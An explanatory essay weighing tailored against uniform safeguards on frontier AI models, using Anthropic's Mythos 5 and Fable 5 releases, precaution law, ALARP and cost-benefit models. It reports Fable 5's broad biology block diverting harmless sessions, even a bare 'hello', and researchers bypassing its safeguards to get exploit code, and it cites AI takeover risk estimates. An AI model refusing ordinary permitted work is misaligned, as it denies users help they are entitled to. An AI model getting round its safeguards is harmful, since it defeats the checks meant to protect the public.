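# Precaution and deployment benefit: should safeguards on frontier AI models be tailored to risk or uniform?

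## What is being decided when a frontier model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers protect against serious harm from these models with safeguards, such as blocking certain requests, restricting who may use the model or protecting it from theft. Developers, and lately governments, have to decide how strict those safeguards should be before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. Since September 2023, companies have published voluntary policies on how they will decide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation that first proposed such policies, lists twelve of them. People still disagree about whether safeguards should depend on each model's assessed risk or be the same for every frontier model.

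Anthropic faced this choice in June 2026 with its new model, Claude Mythos 5. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company asked whether Mythos 5 could significantly help a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known biological weapon. It found this "difficult to say with full confidence" and decided to act as if the answer were yes. It also asked whether the model could replace the few world-leading specialists that a team would need to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic judged that it could not, though this was far less clear than for earlier models.

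The test results were mixed. In one exercise, pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders estimated that the work would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. But chemists who tested whether the model could help with weapons found that it made arithmetic errors, and they had trouble getting ideas from it that went beyond the published literature.

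With that evidence, Anthropic had to decide what to block, for whom and from when. It blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, and requests that could help with hacking. The blocks applied to the public version, Claude Fable 5, while a few vetted organisations got a version with some of the blocks lifted. Anthropic said at launch that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the public version came less than three months after an earlier model of the same class, which had gone only to a handful of organisations.

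### Stages of deployment and kinds of safeguard

Deployment means putting a model to use, and it begins before public release. The developer's own staff use the model in internal deployment, selected outsiders use it in limited deployment, and almost anyone can use it in general deployment. Withholding a model from the public therefore does not remove all the risk. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company policies, warned that an unreleased model can still do harm if it leaks, if someone steals it or if something goes wrong during internal use.

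The main safeguards work at different points, and each has its own way of failing:

- Trained refusals. The developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get round this with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks.
- Classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge risky. They can be jailbroken too, and they make ordinary mistakes. Some developers send a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, an arrangement known as fallback.
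- Access limits. The developer checks who users are and what they want the model for, or admits them in stages. This works only as well as the checking.
- Security against theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the developer's classifiers. Anthropic conceded that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities in this way.
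- Delay. The developer keeps the model back until better safeguards are ready. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company put the delay it had avoided by launching with a crude, very broad classifier at weeks or months.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives two reasons why this is not enough. A user can put the missing knowledge back, in the prompt or through further training, and a thorough filter would remove much information that doctors and security engineers need. So developers combine several safeguards and hope that one catches what another misses. All twelve policies in METR's survey include safeguards on deployment and eleven include protection of the weights, but only nine set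 conditions for halting a deployment.

### What counts as dangerous help

The relevant measure is uplift, the help a model gives a malicious user beyond what that user could get without it. A model that recites a chemistry textbook gives a would-be poisoner nothing new. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, so for Mythos 5, Anthropic had seven chemists with doctorates work on a novel chemical agent with the model's help, and three others work with only the internet. Outside experts graded the results, and the group with the model showed significant uplift. But the trial was small, and a plan that looks good on paper may fail in a laboratory, so there is still much room for argument about how much real danger the model adds.

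Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A request for help with either job could look much like a request from someone who intends harm, and people who intend harm know this. A conversation with a chatbot usually reveals little more than that the research could be misused. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) discussed five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

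Because intent is hard to judge, every safeguard that sorts requests makes two kinds of error. A false positive blocks a harmless request, and a false negative lets a harmful one through. With a given classifier, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A nurse who asks about lab results may not get an answer, so that a disguised harmful request is less likely to get through.

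### Absolute and marginal risk

People who agree on what a model can do can still disagree about its risk, because they compare it with different things. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the model, even if something else would have helped them just as well. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to that from existing models and tools.

Absolute and marginal risk can differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without generative AI, 3% with the models already on the market, and 3.2% once a new model is released. If the new model can do everything the older ones can, its absolute risk is 2.2 percentage points (3.2 − 1) and its marginal risk is 0.2 (3.2 − 3). Ten such releases would raise the yearly chance from 3% to 5%, though the marginal risk of each would look negligible.

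Companies measure a model's risk against different baselines, as the policies in METR's survey show. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline for weapons is a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so a model's measured risk does not shrink when a rival releases something similar. Meta instead asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The answer depends on what else is available, because a model does not uniquely enable a scenario that another product also enables.

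This difference mattered in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 came out. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) with a marginal-risk argument. It had tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they lacked, and a government that looked only at what Fable 5 had done would have overestimated the danger.

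### How strict, and whether strictness should vary

Arguments about safeguards often conflate how strict they should be with whether they should vary with risk. The strictness of tailored safeguards depends on the assessed risk of the model, topic or user. Uniform safeguards are the same for every model in a class, whatever its assessed risk. Either kind can be strict or lenient, although "tailored" can come to sound like "light" because critics of heavy restrictions tend to favour tailoring.

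Each of the four combinations has a real example, or something close to one. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 could not rule out dangerous uplift, so the company released it in 2025 with strict safeguards tailored to the model. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), these were ASL-3 safeguards, the level in its policy aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons misuse and theft of the model. Tailoring also produces lighter treatment, as with Claude Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often than those on the more capable Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released that September, attributes the difference to the wider safety margin on cybersecurity that the company gave Fable 5.1 because of its greater abilities.

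California's Senate Bill 53 takes a uniform approach, requiring every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, but it lets each developer describe its own thresholds. The export controls of June 2026 are the closest example of a safeguard that is both strict and uniform, and they led Anthropic to cut off every user for every purpose.

| | Tailored | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 safeguards, because tests could not rule out uplift | Export controls of June 2026: no access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for any user or purpose |
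| Light | Claude Opus 5: cybersecurity safeguards that trigger less often than those on the more capable Fable 5.1 | California's SB 53: every large frontier developer must publish a safety framework |

The export controls are an imperfect example of strict, uniform safeguards because they covered two models from one company and none from other companies. No government seems to have imposed such safeguards on all frontier models, so the evidence about how they would work is indirect.

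### Tailored to what?

The export controls also show that it matters what a safeguard is tailored to, because a developer can only vary a safeguard according to something it can observe. The controls were tailored to the user and barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Developers vary their safeguards by at least four factors: model, topic, user and stage of release. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers depend on the topic, so a question about virology triggers them, but a request to tidy up a spreadsheet should not. Trusted access loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Developers can also stage a release by giving a model to a few defenders of critical software months before the public gets anything like it. The UK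 government's 2023 guide included fitting safeguards to the stage of deployment among the practices it described, though it endorsed no particular combination of practices.

A single measure can be tailored in one of these respects and uniform in another. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. This rule depends on the model but, as announced, treated all users alike. In June, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry blocks for biology researchers but keep the cybersecurity blocks, which would tailor safeguards by both user and topic. For Fable 5.1, the company made a new assessment of biological risk, then applied the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5.

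Anthropic has called for regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers", while fitting its own safeguards to each model. These positions are compatible because a law could hold every company to the same capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are called for. Different models would then have different safeguards under the same rule.

### The dispute

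The best argument for tailoring is that a safeguard the model's own risk does not justify deprives many people of useful help, makes nobody safer, and damages the credibility of those who warned of the danger. The best argument for uniform safeguards is that nobody can reliably measure a model's danger before release, so protection that depends on the measurement will be missing when the measurement underestimates the danger. Mythos 5 complicates both arguments. Its developer tested it at length and still could not say whether it crossed the threshold for known weapons, which weakens any scheme that needs a clear answer. Yet the tests did distinguish that danger from the danger of new weapons, a distinction a uniform rule would ignore. Developers have tended to err on the side of caution. Several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help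 to novices seeking biological weapons, as AAP reported in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Claims that AI is "not yet dangerous" also need a date. As of December 2026, Anthropic's strongest public model is Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5.2, a version for vetted users. Anthropic reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of knowledge work, it scores 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which was released on September 1. Mythos 5.2 scores 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities and 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon score close to Fable 5.2 on several of the general tests,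 and Gemini scores higher on one.

"Not yet dangerous" is therefore a claim about a particular model and a particular hazard. Anthropic would not make that claim about Mythos 5.1 and cyberattacks. The company treats the model as dangerous when it comes to known biological weapons, without being sure that it is. It judges "with some uncertainty" that the model is not yet dangerous when it comes to new ones, because the model has few original ideas and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed this judgement on the forum LessWrong, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

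## When a precaution is worth its cost

Anthropic blocked most biology questions on Fable 5 to guard against a danger that its tests had neither confirmed nor ruled out. Environmental lawyers have debated for decades when it is right to act on such a suspicion, under what they call the precautionary principle. Almost everyone accepts the weak version of the principle, but critics call the strong version unworkable.

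### Weak and strong precaution

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a danger is no reason to delay acting against it. The usual source is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It covers only "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and calls only for "cost-effective measures", so a government can accept it and still reject a precaution that costs too much.

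The strong version of the precautionary principle bars people from going ahead with a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) finds an early example in the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature. Under the Charter, where people do not fully understand the possible harms, "the activities should not proceed". A 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators went further, according to *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), an account by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which helped convene the meeting. Their statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It applies to any threat to health or the environment, however small, and does not mention cost.

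Under the weak version, Anthropic could block weapons-related requests before anyone had shown that Mythos 5 would help with them, but under the strong version it could not have released the model at all, because its tests had not settled whether the model would help.

Sunstein objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because holding back carries risks too. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its safety is certain protects patients from side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. A developer who withholds a model that could speed up vaccine research takes a similar risk. A rule against doing anything risky until it is proved safe would therefore forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

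In Sunstein's view, people miss this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than missing an equal gain, and they tend to think of nature as benign and new technology as the source of danger. The press would widely report an attack that someone planned with a chatbot, but nobody could identify the patients who died because researchers could not get answers and a treatment arrived a year late.

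Defenders of strong precaution can reply that the Wingspread statement already calls for examining all the alternatives, "including no action". But once officials compare the risks of every alternative, the comparison settles most cases and the burden of proof settles few. A better reply is that a burden of proof does pick an outcome. If the developer cannot show that the model is safe, the model stays unreleased, and nobody is paralysed. But this rule counts the harm from release and ignores the harm from delay, which is Sunstein's complaint. To justify that, a defender needs a reason to treat the two harms differently, for instance that a developer can end a delay but cannot undo a catastrophe.

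Sunstein later accepted a version of that reason. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposed two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst case is a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gave three reasons for singling out catastrophes. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits long after they have left office. And sometimes nobody can put a probability on the worst case.

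These narrower principles give clear guidance only if just one of the options could lead to catastrophe. Someone who expects advanced AI to prevent the next pandemic thinks delay could be catastrophic too. For a single safeguard, the harms are usually very unequal, since a blocked chemistry question may delay a student by an hour and a chemical attack could kill thousands. But the safeguard may block millions of questions for every attack it prevents, so the comparison also depends on how often each happens.

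### Proportionality and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Courts and safety engineers have had to develop workable rules for this kind of weighing. In European and human-rights law, a court reviewing a restriction for proportionality usually asks whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether something less restrictive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden on the people affected.

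Courts apply this test to governments, and a company's voluntary safeguards do not have to pass it, but it is useful for assessing them. Fable 5's biology classifier had a legitimate aim and presumably helped to achieve it. It is harder to say whether a less restrictive safeguard would have worked as well. Anthropic said a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months more. If so, that option did not exist at launch, and the broad classifier became harder to justify with each month that Anthropic had to improve it.

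British safety engineers work to a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner could skip a precaution only by showing that this burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Operators must therefore take some precautions that cost more than their benefits are worth. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has discussed setting the limit at about two to ten times the benefit, with the higher multiples for greater risks. It also treats some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them, and seldom asks for further precautions once a person's yearly chance of death from a hazard is below about one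 in a million.

Like strong precaution, ALARP puts the burden of proof on the operator. But a mine operator only has to show that making the mine safer would cost grossly more than it is worth, not that the mine is safe. ALARP is also tailored to risk, because an operator with a more dangerous plant has to spend more.

Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal ones in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases sketched for frontier AI because they start too late. These typically justify deploying a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. This matters for ALARP because some precautions,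 such as changing the training data, may cost little early on but a great deal once the model is finished.

### The break-even test

The simplest version of the weighing needs four numbers. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without the safeguard, r the share of that chance that the safeguard removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the safeguard, meaning the benefits that users forgo plus the cost of running it. Without the safeguard the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is (1 − r) × p × L. The difference is what the safeguard saves, so it pays when

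p × r × L > C.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, its chance over the coming year is 0.1%, and a classifier would remove 40% of that chance. The classifier's expected saving is 0.001 × 0.4 × $1 trillion = $400 million, so it is not worth installing if it costs $1 billion. Under ALARP with a factor of three, the developer would still have to install it, because $1 billion is less than three times the expected saving.

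Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe above which the safeguard pays: p = C / (r × L). In the example this is $1 billion / (0.4 × $1 trillion), or 0.25%. For the same $1 billion cost, it changes with the loss and with the safeguard's effectiveness as follows:

| | Safeguard removes 40% of the risk | Safeguard removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
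| Loss of $1 trillion | 0.25% | 10% |
| Loss of $100 trillion | 0.0025% | 0.1% |

If the loss is a hundred times larger, the break-even probability is a hundred times smaller, or one in 40,000 for the better safeguard. This is why people who worry about extinction favour safeguards against dangers they consider unlikely. But if the safeguard is weak, that can cancel most of the effect. A classifier that removes only 1% of the risk just breaks even at the original probability of 0.1%, even with a loss of $100 trillion.

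Marginal risk enters the formula through r. If a blocked attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, the block barely reduces the chance of an attack. In the earlier example, where a new model accounts for 0.2 percentage points of a 3.2% yearly risk, even a perfect block on that model removes only about 6% of the risk (0.2 / 3.2).

The test should apply to each increase in strictness as well as to the whole package. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.25%, so the $1 billion classifier exactly breaks even. Suppose also that a narrow version would have removed 30% of the risk for $200 million, and that widening it to remove 40% cost the other $800 million. The narrow version prevents $750 million in expected losses, far more than it costs. The widening prevents another $250 million, less than a third of its cost. Someone who compared only the total cost and benefit would not see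 that the widening wasn't worth it.

The same arithmetic shows when it matters whether safeguards are tailored or uniform. Suppose one of ten models has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and the others have a 0.01% chance each. A safeguard that costs $1 billion per model and removes 40% of the risk saves an expected $4 billion on the dangerous model and $40 million on each of the others. Using it only on the dangerous model gives a net gain of $3 billion, while using it on all ten gives a net loss of about $5.6 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion instead, the safeguard saves an expected $4 billion even on each of the safer models, so all ten should have it. There is therefore less to gain from tailoring as the potential loss grows, even for a developer who knows exactly which model is dangerous.

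### Where the test strains

Nobody knows p anywhere near this precisely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists some estimates of the chance that people lose control of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it at 75% for an unregulated race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Samotsvety Forecasting gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10%. These estimates are for slightly different events, but the spread is still very wide for people who have thought about the question.

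When p is uncertain, the formula can use the average of the estimates, but that average depends almost entirely on the high ones. Suppose a developer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average is about 0.5%, twice the break-even probability in the example, so the safeguard is justified. A developer who settled on a value in between, such as 0.1%, would conclude the opposite. Averaging is the right way to calculate an expected loss, but the high estimate that determines the result may have the least evidence behind it.

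L may have no upper limit if it includes the end of humanity and the loss of all future generations. Then any safeguard with any chance of helping passes the test, however great its burden. But so does releasing a model that has any chance of preventing extinction from some other cause. The test then gives no way to choose between the two, which is the paralysis Sunstein described.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) puts a finite value on the loss from extinction. In his simplest model, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly risk of extinction. He values a year of life at six times an average American's yearly consumption, based on the values of life that economists commonly use for the United States. At a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss is 6% of consumption (1% × 6), less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead.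 At 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so society should shut the AI down at once. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", but they show that the decision can depend on the difference between a 1% risk and a 2% risk, which nobody can currently tell apart.

Even if the risk of extinction is only 1% a year, how long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. On a more cautious assumption that economists also use (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Under that assumption, well-being has a ceiling no matter how rich people become.

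In Jones's second model, society runs the extinction risk only once, when it adopts the AI. On the cautious assumption, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth and up to 7.1% for immediate infinite consumption. If the AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise to 29%. This is because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, and extinction would also take away years of life.

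Giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI improves health. In Jones's calculations, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if there are no health gains, but rises from 30% to 91% if death rates halve, because future people would live longer too. Much of the disagreement about precaution may therefore depend on whether people expect AI to make them richer or to keep them alive. Jones leaves out spending on safety and notes that delaying until the risk is lower may be best.

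The formula also adds up costs and losses without regard to who bears them. A biology classifier mostly burdens biologists and medical staff, whose questions go unanswered, while an attack could harm people who have never used the AI model. Jones's model implies that poor people should be more willing than rich people to accept risk from AI, since extra consumption is worth more to them. If so, a single global safety standard will be too strict for some people and too lax for others.

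Developers also have a distorted view of the balance because they can lose no more than their company is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion pays the full $1 billion cost of the classifier, and a catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion. The company's break-even probability is $1 billion / (0.4 × $50 billion) = 5%, twenty times society's 0.25%. A company can therefore do this calculation honestly and still install far too few safeguards.

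### Keeping the option open

The test so far assumes that a developer decides once, but a developer can often wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more changes the answer when one of the choices is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to build on a piece of wild land. Preserving it this year leaves open the option of building next year, but building on it can't be undone.

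The same thing happens when a company publishes a model's weights, because it can never recall them. Suppose the weights are worth $10 billion to users in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and will do $150 billion of harm once its weights are public. Publishing now has an expected value of 10 + 10 − (10% × 150) = $5 billion, so it is better than never publishing.

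Now suppose that research during the first period will show whether the model is dangerous. If the company waits, users lose the first $10 billion. The company then publishes only if the model is safe, for an expected benefit of 90% × 10 = $9 billion. So it should wait, even though publishing now would do more good than harm on average. If the company learned nothing by waiting, publishing in the second period would bring an expected loss of $5 billion (10 − 15), so it would never publish and waiting would yield no benefit.

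With these numbers, waiting is best once the chance of danger is above about 7%. Someone who only compared publishing now with never publishing would publish even if that chance were as high as about 13%. If the company could withdraw the model after the first period, before it did any harm, releasing it immediately would be worth 10 + 9 = $19 billion, which is better than waiting. A developer who runs a model on its own servers is closer to this position than one who publishes the weights.

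Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out, however, that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility, as in the example, from the loss of something unique. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because a patient may die while a company keeps its option open by waiting for test results.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the same logic to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when the current gain exceeds the product of the chance that the disaster strikes now, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the lasting loss. This is the break-even test again, except that the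 chance of disaster falls with each year without one.

In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one does, the average wait is 20 years. Half the sectors using the technology could not give it up, and the damage would be one to five times what the technology produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If output grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology and 2% with the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

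Adoption should take almost 60 years if the growth rate is 3.8%. A more powerful technology does more damage if things go wrong, and when growth is fast, a short delay gives up relatively little of the total benefit. This reverses the common argument that the more useful AI is, the more urgent it is to release it, but only when the possible damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

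Acemoglu and Lensman also give a reason to tailor rules by use. Firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and a tax can slow them down. But a tax at the same rate for every sector cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. It can fully correct the problem only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the firms in them. Their counterexample is disinformation on social media, which may be terrible for democracy and profitable for the platforms. A regulator that knows roughly which sectors are most harmful can do better than no regulation by keeping those sectors from using the technology for a time and leaving the others free.

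Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the parameters are highly uncertain, so the 40 to 60 years is not a forecast. They accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, in which case a good classifier could replace some of the delay. They assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

### When only deployment reveals the danger

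That last assumption may be wrong for AI. Outside researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. If only deployment reveals the danger, the two-period example no longer favors waiting. A company that waits learns nothing, so it never publishes and gets nothing, while publishing now is still worth $5 billion.

The company can do better than either option by first giving the model to a tenth of its users, for a tenth of the benefit, and keeping the power to withdraw it. If the model is dangerous, it does a tenth of the harm before the company notices and withdraws it. The trial is worth $1 billion − (10% × $15 billion), or −$0.5 billion, in the first period. The company then releases the model to everyone in the 90% of cases where it is safe, which adds $9 billion. The total is $8.5 billion, nearly as good as waiting in the case where waiting was informative.

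The case for a small trial depends on harm growing in proportion to use. That is plausible for bad medical advice or fraud, but not for a pandemic, which a single user could start. If a dangerous model does the full $150 billion of harm even in the small trial, the trial is worth 1 − 15 + 9 = −$5 billion, which is worse than doing nothing. So a developer can reasonably deploy a model to learn about common, small harms and still hold back capabilities where a single failure could do the full harm. Vetting the trial's users helps only if it would catch the one user who would cause that failure.

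According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), the economist Joshua Gans has shown that when people learn about a technology by adopting it, they should generally adopt it faster. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. At each date the firm decides how far to scale up, and it cannot scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may suffer less than society does if the technology turns out badly, or gain more if it turns out well.

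Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no rule gives a regulator a better worst-case result than a speed limit that adapts to new information. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further, moving the limit as good or bad news comes in. The worst case is taken over everything the firm might know and every difference between its interests and society's that the model allows. The rule works because a firm goes slower than the limit only when it sees value in waiting, and society shares in that value.

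The speed limit is a tailored ceiling on scale, since it depends on the evidence about the technology. The regulator can set it without knowing what the firm knows, but has to work out what it would do in the firm's place. For a frontier model, that means quantifying dangers that people disagree about.

### What a delay buys

Waiting is worth more if the developer uses the time to make the model safer. The crucial unknown is then how much safety research achieves, which is r in the break-even formula and gets much less attention than p. Gan shows how much depends on r by modeling a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety.

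The scenario covers the race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, with three quarters of the risk falling in the last three months. Gan takes the 18-month and 75% figures from the AI Futures Project and describes them as judgments, not estimates. A regulator then promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and that no stage of development will come more than a year late, so that a rival cannot catch up.

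Keeping both promises may be impossible. Without safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan's baseline assumes, and the company puts all its computing power into it, each halving takes 2.9 months. All the halvings together would take 17.2 of the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus a year's delay). If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the baseline (17.2 / 30), no policy can keep both promises.

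Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. The company spends the first year on safety research alone. It then develops its models at the original pace and puts the rest of its computing power into safety. Because its total computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes a much smaller share. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had, but over the first two years they lose all of it.

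Customers would lose much less service to the precaution if the regulator knew more about how well safety research works. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the baseline, the policy of this type with the smallest loss would take away only 4.1% of five-year services, also with a remaining risk of 8%. A regulator who is unsure has to make the company prepare for the worse case, so customers lose more. That gives governments a practical reason to measure how well safety research works, which Gan says nobody has yet done in terms of risk.

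The results depend on some generous assumptions. Gan's baseline for productivity comes from treating another of the AI Futures Project's scenarios as if it were a 12-month pause. More importantly, the results assume that what researchers learn from early models will keep protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models improve, the year of safety research is no longer enough even at baseline productivity. The productivity requirements did not change when Gan repeated the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% and lowered the ceiling to match.

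Slowing down can even increase the risk. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which is the same at any speed. If safety research achieves nothing, a slower company spends more time with dangerous models. Under that assumption, a rule that reserves computing power for customers and safety research stretches the scenario's 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the company do its research with models 21 months out of date raises it by 16.8 points. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the early models are fairly safe and the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 makes a catastrophe more likely.

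## What unneeded strictness costs users

A delay keeps a model from everyone. A block on one subject affects only the people who ask about that subject, but it can cost them help they cannot get elsewhere. Critics who want a developer to lift such a block rely on three premises, whether or not they spell them out:

1. The model adds little danger in the area the block covers.
2. The block takes away real benefits.
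3. No cheaper measure would give the same protection.

The third premise matters because a developer who has a less burdensome measure should switch to it rather than drop the block and put nothing in its place. Claude Fable 5 is a good test of all three premises because Anthropic launched it with a biology block it knew was too broad, then narrowed the block two months later.

### The biology block on Fable 5

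When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers sent almost all questions about biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-funded groups might want help with high-risk research and models had become better at practical science. It gave the example of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

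Anthropic's tests also suggested that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it chose the broad block over a delay, knowing that the block would frustrate biologists.

Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first message of nearly every session, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. In one session he had typed only "hello". *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that other users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

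Anthropic had said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions, on average, involved a fallback on any topic. Both accounts can be true. Suppose 40 of 1,000 sessions, or 4%, include a fallback. If biologists ran those 40 sessions and no others, every one of their sessions was affected. The average across all users is therefore a poor measure of how much fallbacks affect the few who work on the blocked subject.

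The fallback rate also depends on the task. When Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, the model fell back in roughly 8% of the tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

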